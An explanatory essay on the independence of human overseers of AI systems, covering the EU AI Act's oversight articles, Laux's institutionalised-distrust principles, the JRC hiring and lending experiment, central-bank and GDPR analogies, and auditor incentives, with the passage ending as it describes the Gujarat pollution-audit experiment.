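# The independence and auditability of human oversight roles for AI systems

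## Who oversees AI systems, and what the rules ask of them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, so that someone can step in or raise the alarm when something goes wrong. Legislators require it, companies promise it in their policies, and customers sometimes write it into contracts. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports that supporters expect oversight to make AI systems safer and more accurate, to protect values such as dignity and accountability, and to give the public a reason to trust the technology. Empirical research suggests that people often oversee AI badly. Some lack the skill, while others are in no position to object or know that nobody will check whether they did the job.

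A caseworker in a public benefits office might use an algorithm that scores each application and recommends approval or refusal, which she then confirms or rejects. Her employer chose her for this task, probably by adding it to a job she already had. The same employer sets her caseload, appraises her work and can move or dismiss her. If she confirmed every recommendation without reading the files, her work would look the same as that of a colleague who read every file and agreed, at least while the algorithm was right. Some applicants she wrongly refused would appeal, and a run of successful appeals might eventually attract attention, but those she wrongly approved would not report the error.

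An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI laboratory, with access to its internal systems, and tests its models for dangerous behaviour. A testing organisation employs the evaluator, but the laboratory chooses that organisation, or at least agrees to let it in. Contracts vary, but unless they provide otherwise, the laboratory can end the arrangement or let it lapse. If the evaluator did nothing, the laboratory might know, but it would have little reason to complain. Outsiders would see a report with few findings and couldn't tell from it whether the model was safe or the evaluator hadn't tested it.

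Both women are overseers. The appointer is whoever chooses an overseer, renews her appointment or can end it. The overseen party is the organisation whose system or conduct she examines. In the benefits office, the same body is both appointer and overseen party. In the laboratory, the testing organisation stands between the evaluator and the overseen party, but the overseen party still has a large say in whether she comes back next year.

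European law adds the terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond personal purposes. The benefits office is a deployer, and the firm that sold it the algorithm is the provider.

### First-degree and second-degree overseers

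The caseworker can change a decision before it reaches the applicant, while the evaluator mostly examines what other people have already built. Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, bases a taxonomy on this difference. He classes people as first-degree overseers if their involvement could have changed the initial output, a test he calls counterfactual influence. Doctors who use a diagnostic tool qualify, as do judges who consult a risk score and content moderators who decide whether a post stays up.

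A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor, reviewer or appeals body, comes in after the initial output and can only correct it. Oversight can have more than one layer. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderators decide on some posts and an Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the Board decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

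It is harder to say who oversees a fully automated system. When a bank's system automatically blocks suspicious card payments, nobody judges individual payments. But a developer has already decided how likely fraud must be before the system blocks a payment, and that choice affects every later refusal. Laux would decide case by case whether developers count as first-degree overseers. He is most willing to give them oversight duties when a system keeps changing after launch, because the user could not keep up with it alone.

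The test is weak because it depends only on what a person could have changed. A caseworker who has never rejected a recommendation is still a first-degree overseer, because she could have rejected one. The taxonomy identifies an overseer's place in a process but leaves open whether she achieves anything there. It also fits the evaluator a little awkwardly, because Laux built it around decisions on patients, defendants or posts, and an unreleased model has not yet been used to make any. If the laboratory has agreed to hold back a release if the evaluator objects, she has some influence on the initial outcome. If she only reviews and reports, she is better described as a second-degree overseer.

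Laux then names two reasons why overseers fail. One is lack of competence. Overseers may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, or from the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human forecast even after seeing that the algorithm does better. Ben Green, whose survey of oversight policies Laux draws on, concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight functions assigned to them. Laux does not think the evidence supports a general verdict on overseers' reliability, but he infers from experiments on advice-taking that untrained overseers are more likely to defer to the machine, while experts may lose accuracy by trusting themselves over it.

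The other reason is wrong incentives. An overseer may have too little time to form her own view, or may be bored. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a motive to go easy on the client. Combining the two reasons with the two degrees of oversight gives four areas of concern, which Laux labels A to D. The examples in the table apply his labels to the two imagined overseers.

| | First-degree overseer | Second-degree overseer |
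|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | A: the caseworker cannot tell when the score is wrong | B: the evaluator lacks the skill to find a hidden fault |
| Wrong incentives | C: the caseworker has a few minutes per file and a queue to clear | D: the evaluator's employer wants the contract renewed |

The remedies differ by row. Training may help in areas A and B, but it does little in C and D, where the overseer may know that something is wrong and keep quiet because speaking up would harm her interests.

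### What the provider must make possible

Laux describes the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, as the first comprehensive law on the risks of AI. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 governs how providers design these systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article's final text.

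Under Article 14(1), the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

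Article 14(4) is the most concrete part. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any given case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
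- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification there is an extra rule that two people must confirm a match.

Some of the abilities an overseer needs are hard to secure by design. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A study this small, covering one injury, is a weak basis for any general rate, but because the participants were clinicians doing a clinical task, the result casts some doubt on the hope that expertise protects against deference to AI.

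While the Act was still a proposal, the European Parliament wanted Article 14(1) to require that a "thorough investigation after an incident" also be possible. Laux, writing before the text was settled, thought this wording might bring second-degree oversight within the article. The final version omits it and refers only to the period when the system is in use.

### Whom the deployer must assign

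Article 26, which was Article 29 in the draft that Laux analysed, sets out the duties of deployers. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor its operation, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

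Neither article defines the four qualities. According to the Act's preamble, competence includes an adequate level of "AI literacy", roughly a working understanding of AI systems and their risks. The Act requires no certificate or minimum number of training hours. Authority most naturally means power over the output. European data protection regulators had earlier described meaningful human involvement as requiring someone with "authority and competence to change the decision", to rule out employees who merely approve whatever a machine produces. Support could mean time, tools or staff. The Parliament had proposed the more concrete phrase "necessary resources".

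*Human oversight of AI systems*, a lawyer's commentary from In Principle, points out that the sentence on assigning oversight, read literally, settles who should receive the task but does not quite oblige the deployer to have any oversight. Article 14 does not supply that obligation, since it requires a provider only to make oversight possible, not to build a system that cannot run without it. Two other provisions give the literal reading some support. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and the biometric rule looks like an exception, which would suggest that human checks are otherwise optional.

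The commentator rejects that reading, with good reason. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and under Article 13 those instructions must describe the oversight measures. Under Article 27, some deployers must also describe how they implement human oversight when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, which would be an odd requirement if they were free to have none. The preamble also supports the commentator's view. However, a careless provider might leave oversight out of the instructions, and then the duty to follow them would not require any. The commentator would still find a duty in Article 26(2), read in the light of the Act's purpose, but the drafters could have made that argument unnecessary by stating the duty explicitly.

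In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), legal scholars at KU Leuven, see another problem in how the Act divides oversight among the provider, the deployer and the individuals whom the deployer appoints. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures without knowing the setting in which people will use them. The deployer knows the setting, but its role in the Act is largely to carry out the provider's measures. Article 14 does not explicitly mention organisational measures, as opposed to technical ones. The burden may then fall on the appointed individuals, "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". Corrêa and colleagues argue that the deployer's freedom under Article 26(3) should carry a duty to specify and test the overseer's tasks before handing them over. That is a sensible reading, though the article does not expressly state this duty.

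### The overseer's own position

Articles 14 and 26 give the overseer considerable power over the AI system on paper, but they do not protect her position. Beyond requiring the qualities just listed, they do not regulate how the deployer selects her. They set no rules on her pay or length of service, and they do not forbid the deployer to dismiss, demote or reassign her for overriding the system too often.

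The word "authority" might give overseers some protection. A regulator could argue that an overseer who loses her post each time she overrides the machine has no real authority to override it. The argument is decent, but someone would have to win it first, and even then it would establish a breach by the deployer without necessarily giving her the job back. Ordinary employment law may also help. It still applies because Article 26(3) leaves a deployer's other obligations under European and national law intact, but its protection varies from country to country, and legislators did not write it with AI overseers in mind.

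Articles 14 and 26 do not use the word "independence", but legislators addressed it elsewhere in the Act. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory arm for AI, to appoint "independent external experts and auditors". They also preserve the independence of national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

The evaluator in the laboratory gets even less from these provisions. Article 14 concerns high-risk systems in use and does not apply to AI models as such, so it does not cover a person testing an unreleased general-purpose model. Her position depends on what her employer and the laboratory have agreed.

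The two articles also do little to ensure that anyone would notice an idle overseer. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that the output doesn't show whether an overseer has the capability Article 14 requires. A regulator can see that the deployer assigned and trained someone, but both facts are poor evidence that she would catch an error. He seems right about the caseworker, whose file would show only a name, a course certificate and a long row of confirmations.

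### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment and credit decisions, both articles apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by the European safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervisory authorities.

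The Act applies to a high-risk system that entered service before the relevant date only once the system's design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely without having to comply with Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If the benefits office installs its algorithm before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the caseworker may not get the training and authority that Article 26 requires until August 2030.

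Two smaller changes affect overseers. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the "necessary competence", so the weaker rule should not lower the standard for them, though it removes a second provision they might have relied on. The Commission may also now limit how Article 14 applies to certain AI products where sector-specific law already gives equivalent protection, but it may not limit Article 26 in this way.

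### Institutionalised distrust

Laux proposes designing human oversight of AI with the expectation that some overseers will be unreliable. He borrows this principle, institutionalised distrust, from democratic theory, chiefly from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Democracies hold periodic elections, divide powers and let courts review officials because their designers assumed that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Sztompka calls the result the paradox of democracy: citizens can reasonably trust institutions designed on the assumption that the people in them may fail. Juries follow the same logic, since twelve jurors are harder to bribe than one.

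Sztompka lists twelve such principles, and Laux condenses them into six for the oversight of AI:

1. Justification: whoever introduces an AI system should show, ideally with test results, that its overseers can do their job.
2. Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they do not become captive to a client who might rehire them.
3. Collective decisions: several people should decide together, so that one biased or corruptible member does less damage.
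4. Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body should hold all the power, and bodies of similar skill should check one another.
5. Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms should be able to complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails.
6. Transparency: the public should be able to learn whether a human is really involved, how the oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

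Laux expects every principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, though the second and fourth apply only to second-degree overseers. He is less confident about the principles' effect on competence. Rotation may remove an auditor just as she has learned how a system works, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Groups can correct their members' errors, but they can also amplify them or become polarised, and a group of two is almost always too small for averaging judgements to help. He bases these expectations on theory and on research on other institutions. He has not tested them on AI overseers, and he calls for more research on how incentives affect their performance.

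Laux also derives the six principles for public bodies first. They suit the caseworker, whose office exercises public authority and owes a justification to the people it judges. Applying them to the evaluator inside a private company needs more argument, because a company has no voters and an outsider may have no right to demand its reasons. Laux claims only that the principles may be relevant there, and he points to Meta's Oversight Board as a company's version of an appeals system.

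The six principles mostly guard against bad overseers and do much less to protect good overseers from bad appointers, which is a further limit for both women. Laux considers making overseers liable for failures that result from intent or negligence, as doctors already are. Rotation helps somewhat, because an auditor who must leave anyway has less to gain from pleasing the client. But none of the six principles specifies who may dismiss her before her term is up. A caseworker is worse off than before if she is liable for missed errors while her manager can remove her for catching too many.

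## What it means for an overseer to be independent

An overseer is independent of a party, for a given kind of decision, to the extent that the party cannot use its control over her position to change what she decides or reports. Her position includes her appointment, pay, workload, budget and chances of promotion or renewal. For example, a manager who can remove a caseworker for catching too many errors limits her independence.

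Under this definition, calling an overseer "independent" is incomplete without saying whom they are independent of, in which decisions, and what protects that independence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding on head scans, front-line doctors act on its results, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The radiologist is probably independent of the doctors she audits, since they can't promote or dismiss her. But she still depends on the hospital, which may have bought the tool to save money.

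An overseer can also be independent in some decisions and dependent in others. The evaluator inside an AI laboratory may be free to write what she likes about the tests she ran, while the laboratory decides which tests she may run. Freeing her from one party's influence can expose her to another's. If a ministry paid her, the laboratory could no longer threaten her income, but the ministry could, and it might want a domestic laboratory to succeed.

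An overseer's formal independence consists of the protections written into law or contract. Her actual independence is the degree to which her findings are free of the overseen party's influence. Judging that requires knowing whether she would have reported the same thing if the overseen party had wanted a different answer, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### Impartiality, competence, authority and access

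Four other properties are easy to confuse with independence. An impartial overseer favours neither result. A competent one can recognise a fault, one with authority can change or stop something, and one with access can see the material she needs.

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review treatment plans from an AI tool called DocBot. Suppose the hospital gave this job to one of the following people, each of whom has only one of the five properties.

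- Independence: a retired judge with a fixed term that the hospital cannot shorten. She wants DocBot gone whatever its record, knows no medicine, sees only monthly totals and can do no more than write letters.
- Impartiality: a temporary clerk with no feelings about DocBot either way. The hospital can end her contract any Friday, and she has no medical training, no patient files and no power to change a plan.
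- Competence: a specialist who would spot a bad plan at once. She owns shares in DocBot's maker, the hospital can dismiss her at will, and she has neither the files nor the power to act on them.
- Authority: a ward manager who can cancel any plan. He can't read a scan or open a file, and the hospital pays him a bonus for quick discharges.
- Access: a database administrator who can open every record. He doesn't understand them, cannot alter a plan, recommended DocBot in the first place and reports to the director who bought it.

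None of them would be much use to a patient. The article supposes that DocBot is right in 90 per cent of cases and human doctors in 80 per cent, so a doctor who replaced every plan with her own would lower accuracy by ten percentage points, however free she was from pressure. The article also warns that a doctor with no authority to change DocBot's decisions may still make patients trust those decisions more.

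*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit her role. Causal power is roughly authority, and the knowledge depends on both access and competence. Independence isn't on the list, but it clearly helps protect fitting intentions. In one of the paper's examples, a human resources manager must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable. Even if she means well, she may then do the oversight badly, because her employer has given her a reason to leave the shortlist uncorrected.

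### The argument for independence

The case for making overseers independent rests on three premises:

1. The overseen party gains when faults go unreported.
2. Whoever controls an overseer's position can reward her for leniency.
3. Overseers respond to such rewards.

If the party being overseen controls the overseer's position, she will probably report fewer faults than she finds, or look less hard for them. Taking that control away should make her reports more honest.

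An overseen party benefits from silence about only some faults. A bank whose model approves bad loans loses its own money and would usually want to know. A benefits office that wrongly refuses applicants harms them but saves money on each refusal. A company may also want to know about a fault without regulators or customers finding out, and the manager in charge may expect to change jobs before any harm appears. The case for independence is therefore strongest where a fault hurts outsiders or shows up late.

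An appointer can reward leniency only with some control over the overseer's position and some way of seeing how lenient she is. Employers often have both. Software can count the caseworker's overrides, and the laboratory can read the evaluator's findings. The reward can be unintentional. A manager who appraises caseworkers by the number of files they close will favour those who confirm quickly, even if he wants them to catch errors. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after each override may hold back from overriding when she thinks she could not explain her decision well.

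The most disputed premise is that overseers respond to rewards, because doctors, auditors and lawyers are taught that they have duties to people other than whoever pays them, and a professional body can expel members who breach those duties. These norms probably work well against a crude demand to lie, but they work less well on borderline findings, where an honest person can talk herself into the convenient answer. Auditors in Gujarat had professional duties, yet they reported factory pollution more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them, among other things. Few AI overseers have a professional body to enforce such duties.

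Norms also do not protect against selection. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and half lenient, and no reward can change how strict any of them is. A laboratory renews every lenient evaluator and replaces every strict one with a random draw from the same pool. After one round, 25 per cent of its evaluators are strict, after two 12.5 per cent, and after three about 6 per cent. No evaluator has given in to pressure, and the lenient ones may honestly believe their findings. So the argument holds even if overseers never respond to rewards, provided the appointer can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones.

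One can accept all this and still object to the remedy because outsiders know too little. Someone who works with a system every day knows where it tends to break, while a stranger with a guaranteed term may not. This is a real drawback, but it comes from the overseer's distance from the system rather than from job security. A company can give a protected outsider access to the system, and lawmakers can protect an insider's position. Still, if the evaluator relies on the company's engineers to explain what she is looking at, the company can punish an unwelcome report by making them less available.

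### Professionals overseeing a discriminating AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. People sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that overseers side with their employers. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, each received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and chose how much to repay. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

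The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 received no AI advice, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 received advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Each HR professional earned money for every arithmetic problem that one of her chosen applicants had completed, and each banker received what one of her chosen borrowers repaid.

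The warning made little difference. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair models removed the preference for women, while the generic ones moved choices towards men and against Italians.

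The evidence that human oversight failed to neutralise the generic models is firmer than the evidence on how far those models moved choices towards men. The conference paper reports an outright bias against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account, repeats this in its summary, but one passage of its analysis reports only that discrimination against men fell. The longer account finds the reversal, from bias against men to bias against women, most clearly among male professionals.

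The earnings also suggest that an organisation can gain from a faulty system. Bankers with a generic model got back an average of 109.8 units per 100 lent, and would have got 119.8 if they had followed every recommendation. Bankers with a fair model got back 107.2, and would have got 114.9. A profit-seeking lender would therefore have preferred the generic model, which discriminated but would have returned about five units more per 100 lent if bankers had always followed it. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers kept no separate data for testing the models and so may have overstated their accuracy.

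The finding about employers comes from interviews that the researchers held after the experiment with 13 participants who volunteered. Most saw it as their job to represent their employer's view and did not want to challenge company guidelines. One, who worked in German finance, said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The Joint Research Centre's own news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness, but does not mention how few people this finding is based on.

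Thirteen volunteers are enough to show that the attitude exists, but not how common it is. The experiment can't show that either, because it included no employer who could promote, dismiss or decline to rehire participants for their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues also found no link between whether participants said they had relied on the AI and whether they had followed it. If people know so little about their own decisions, we should also be somewhat cautious about what they say about whose side they would take at work.

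Subject to those limits, the project suggests that freeing an overseer from her employer doesn't make her impartial. Participants answered to no employer during the game, but their own preferences still made them less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The interviews also suggest that some overseers feel no conflict between fairness and the employer's interest, because they regard serving the employer as the job. Protection from dismissal helps an overseer who would speak up if it were safe, but does little for one who thinks it isn't her place and needs someone to tell her what her job is for.

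### Independence over goals and over means

Economists faced a similar problem with central banks. Governments facing elections are tempted to tolerate inflation in return for a short boom, so many economists wanted to take monetary policy out of their control. Central bank independence was "all the rage" in the early 1990s, Debelle later recalled in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own objectives, such as an inflation target, and instrument independence if it is free to choose the means, such as the level of interest rates.

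They argued that a central bank should be free to choose how to pursue its goal, but not to choose the goal itself. Keeping inflation steady can make output less steady, and society should decide how much of one to give up for the other. If elected politicians state the goal clearly, they can also hold the bank to account for missing it. The Bank of England has worked roughly this way since 1997: the government sets the inflation target and the Bank sets interest rates.

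A person overseeing an AI system makes a similar trade-off between missed errors and needless interventions. Suppose a missed error does *w* times as much harm as a needless override, and the caseworker puts the chance that a recommendation is wrong at *p*. She should override it when *w* × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10 per cent if a missed error is nine times as harmful.

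Choosing *w* is a decision about goals, because it depends on how much a wrongly refused benefit matters compared with a wasted hour or a wrong payment. The caseworker's training does not entitle her to decide that alone. Estimating *p* is a matter of means, for which she needs freedom to read the whole file, phone the applicant or ask a colleague. A manager who never tells her what to conclude but allows only three minutes per file still takes away much of that freedom.

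AI oversight differs from central banking in who should set the goal. A government can set the inflation target, even though it is tempted to let inflation rise, because voters watch the target. If a laboratory sets its own evaluator's goals, it can ask her to look only for dangers it is confident she won't find. AI overseers should therefore have instrument independence, with goals set by someone other than the overseen party, such as a legislature or regulator. Where no such body exists, as may be the case under a voluntary agreement, the laboratory should at least publish the evaluator's goals before she starts, so that it can't narrow them after seeing her results.

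An evaluator should also have a little goal independence. An inflation target is a single number that people can agree on in advance, but nobody can list every way a new AI model might be dangerous. If she finds something serious outside her brief, she should be free to report it.

Instrument independence need not give the overseer the final decision. Debelle and Fischer mention a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government may overrule the central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. A laboratory could likewise keep the right to release a model over the evaluator's objection if it publishes the objection and its reply. This would make the laboratory more reluctant to overrule the evaluator on anything important.

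### Scoring formal independence

Actual independence is hard to observe, so researchers have often measured legal protections instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that central bank independence has several possible definitions, but that discussion has increasingly focused on institutional arrangements.

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index of central bank independence based on the laws of 72 countries. They scored each law from 0 (least independence) to 1 (most) on 16 items covering the governor's position, control over policy, the bank's objectives and limits on lending to the government. They then averaged the scores, giving the governor's position a fifth of the weight. In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the method to regulatory agencies. His index gives equal weight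 to the agency head's position, the board's position, relations with government and parliament, financial and organisational autonomy, and regulatory powers.

The items on the head of the institution apply easily to AI overseers. Two hypothetical examples are an inspector who examines the AI systems that government offices use and a reviewer whom an AI company employs to check its models before release. For the reviewer, the company's chief executive takes the place of a minister. Each score column gives the 1992 index's score first and Gilardi's second.

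| Item | The inspector | Score | The reviewer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of office | Seven years | 0.75 / 0.80 | Four years | 0.25 / 0.40 |
| Who appoints | The cabinet | 0.25 / 0.25 | The chief executive | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Dismissal | Only for misconduct or incapacity | 0.83 / 0.67 | At any time, for any reason | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Other posts | None | 1.00 / 1.00 | With the chief executive's permission | 0.50 / 0.50 |
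| Reappointment | Not possible | no item / 1.00 | Any number of times | no item / 0.00 |
| Simple average | | 0.71 / 0.74 | | 0.19 / 0.18 |

The ranking is sensible, but the averages can be misleading. The reviewer gets credit for a four-year term even though the chief executive can end it at any time. If the company lengthened the term to nine years, she would score 1.00 for it on both indices and her averages would rise to 0.38 and 0.30, but she would be no safer from dismissal. Averaging lets a high score on one protection offset a low score on another, while in practice one missing protection can make another worthless. Anyone who uses these indices on AI overseers should look at the lowest scores before the average.

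The items cover only formal rules, so an overseer could score high on every one and still face pressure. The inspector might hope to work for an AI company after her seven-year term and go easy on likely employers. The cabinet can't dismiss her for a harsh report, but it might cut her budget after one. The reviewer might be well known in her field and have standing offers from rival companies. Her chief executive could dismiss her, but doing so would bring bad publicity, so she may speak more freely than the inspector does. She could lose that freedom if her reputation or the job market declined, which is a good reason to want formal protection as well.

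Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that greater legal independence of central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often, whatever term the law set. A similar record for AI overseers would show how long each one stayed in the job and whether they left soon after a critical report. This record would not be enough to establish independence, because a compliant overseer may also keep the job for decades. The three economists made the same point about compliant governors.

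### An employee who oversees her employer

European data protection law already provides for an overseer who may work for the organisation she oversees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities and some companies to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. She may be a member of their staff. If the organisation's AI system processes personal data, her job includes checking whether that use complies with the GDPR.

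Article 38(3) of the GDPR gives a data protection officer three protections. Her employer must ensure that she receives no instructions on how to carry out her tasks, and it may not dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She also reports directly to the highest level of management. She may have other duties, but under Article 38(6) the employer must ensure that they do not create a conflict of interests.

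An officer who takes instructions as an employee can still be independent in certain decisions. Her employer can tell her when to come to work, but not what to conclude about a customer database. In guidelines from 2017, European data protection regulators interpreted the officer's protections broadly. In their view, an employer may not tell her how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the authorities. A delayed promotion can count as a penalty, and so can merely threatening her with a penalty. The regulators also thought that heads of marketing, HR or IT would usually have a conflict of interests if they served as the officer, because they decide how the organisation uses the data.

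In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the officer has instrument independence, and her goals come from the legislature rather than her employer. But her authority is weak, because management can go ahead with a system she has advised against. The caseworker, by contrast, can change a decision but has no special protection if she does.

Article 38(3) of the GDPR leaves an employer several ways to influence its data protection officer. The employer negotiates her salary and chooses who gets the job, so it can pick someone mild whom it will never need to penalise. The GDPR sets no minimum term, so the employer can also offer a short appointment and see how she behaves. The ban on dismissal covers only removal "for performing" her tasks. An employer that cites a reorganisation may not be breaking the law, and she would have to show that the reason was a pretext. Courts have since had to decide how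 much further national law may go in protecting her.

Legislators could give AI overseers under the EU's AI Act similar protection, and would need to change little for an evaluator or a chief reviewer. The caseworker is harder to protect because her office has to instruct her on who qualifies for a benefit, so a ban on instructions could cover only her judgement that a particular recommendation is wrong. Her manager must also be able to correct her if she overrides carelessly, and in a single case careless and conscientious overrides can look alike. A sensible rule would let the manager act on overrides that turned out to be mistaken, but not simply on how many she makes. A single officer can report directly to top management, but this would be unworkable for four hundred caseworkers. They might do better with one protected officer to whom any of them could report pressure.

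## Who chooses and pays the overseer

Organisations usually choose and pay their own auditors. A company hires the accountants who examine its books, and an AI laboratory picks the evaluators who test its models. This makes some sense, since the organisation knows what expertise the work needs, but it also means the organisation can end up with a lenient auditor.

The company can choose someone who is sincerely lenient, reward leniency with renewal, or narrow the field to people who depend on the fee. Suppose it offers low pay and only two weeks for testing. A university group with its own grants may refuse, while a start-up with salaries to pay accepts. The company then has the evaluator with the most to lose from a dispute, without having asked about its opinions or threatened it. Low fees also exclude evaluators who test thoroughly, because thorough testing costs more than the fee.

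A remedy for one of these problems can leave another unsolved or make it worse. If the laboratory can't end a long contract early, the evaluator has less reason to please it to get renewed, but the laboratory will choose more carefully whom it signs. An evaluator with outside funding doesn't depend on the laboratory's fee, but the laboratory can still pick the most sympathetic of the evaluators funded this way.

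The main argument for letting companies choose their own auditors is that some want a strict one, because customers and insurers put more trust in a strict auditor's clean report. Accounting firms do rely on their reputations to attract clients. However, this works only if outsiders can tell strict auditors from lenient ones before something goes wrong, which is hard because clean reports look much alike. The companies with the most to hide also have the least reason to hire a strict auditor, so strict auditors would mostly work for the companies that need them least.

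### What an adverse report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a client's AI system. Future renewals with this client are worth 500 to her, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an adverse report would lose them. Reporting the fault would therefore cost her 0.6 × 500 = 300 on average.

A false clean report costs her nothing unless someone catches it. If the regulator catches 5 per cent of such reports, the penalty must be more than 6,000 for its expected cost to exceed 300. That is twelve times what the renewals are worth.

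Penalties that large are hard to collect, because a small testing organisation may not have 6,000. The regulator could take away its licence instead, but the organisation would lose only its existing business. If each client is worth 500, losing the licence is a sufficient deterrent only if the organisation has more than twelve clients. Few companies build the most advanced AI models. An auditor with five of them as clients would lose 2,500, so the regulator would have to catch more than 12 per cent of false reports to deter it.

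If a public body instead assigns auditors by lot every year, an auditor's report no longer affects her chance of getting the same client again. The 300 disappears, and in this simple model even a small penalty makes honesty the better choice.

Even under random assignment, if proper testing costs 40, the overseer can save that money by writing a clean report without testing anything. At a 5 per cent detection rate, the penalty must exceed 800 to stop her. The client could also offer her a bribe or a job worth 300, which would give her as much reason to misreport as she had before random assignment. Someone still has to check her work, but the checks and penalties can be much more modest than when the client chooses her.

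### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested a reform of this kind in audits of factory pollution. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

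Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, with these changes:

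- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
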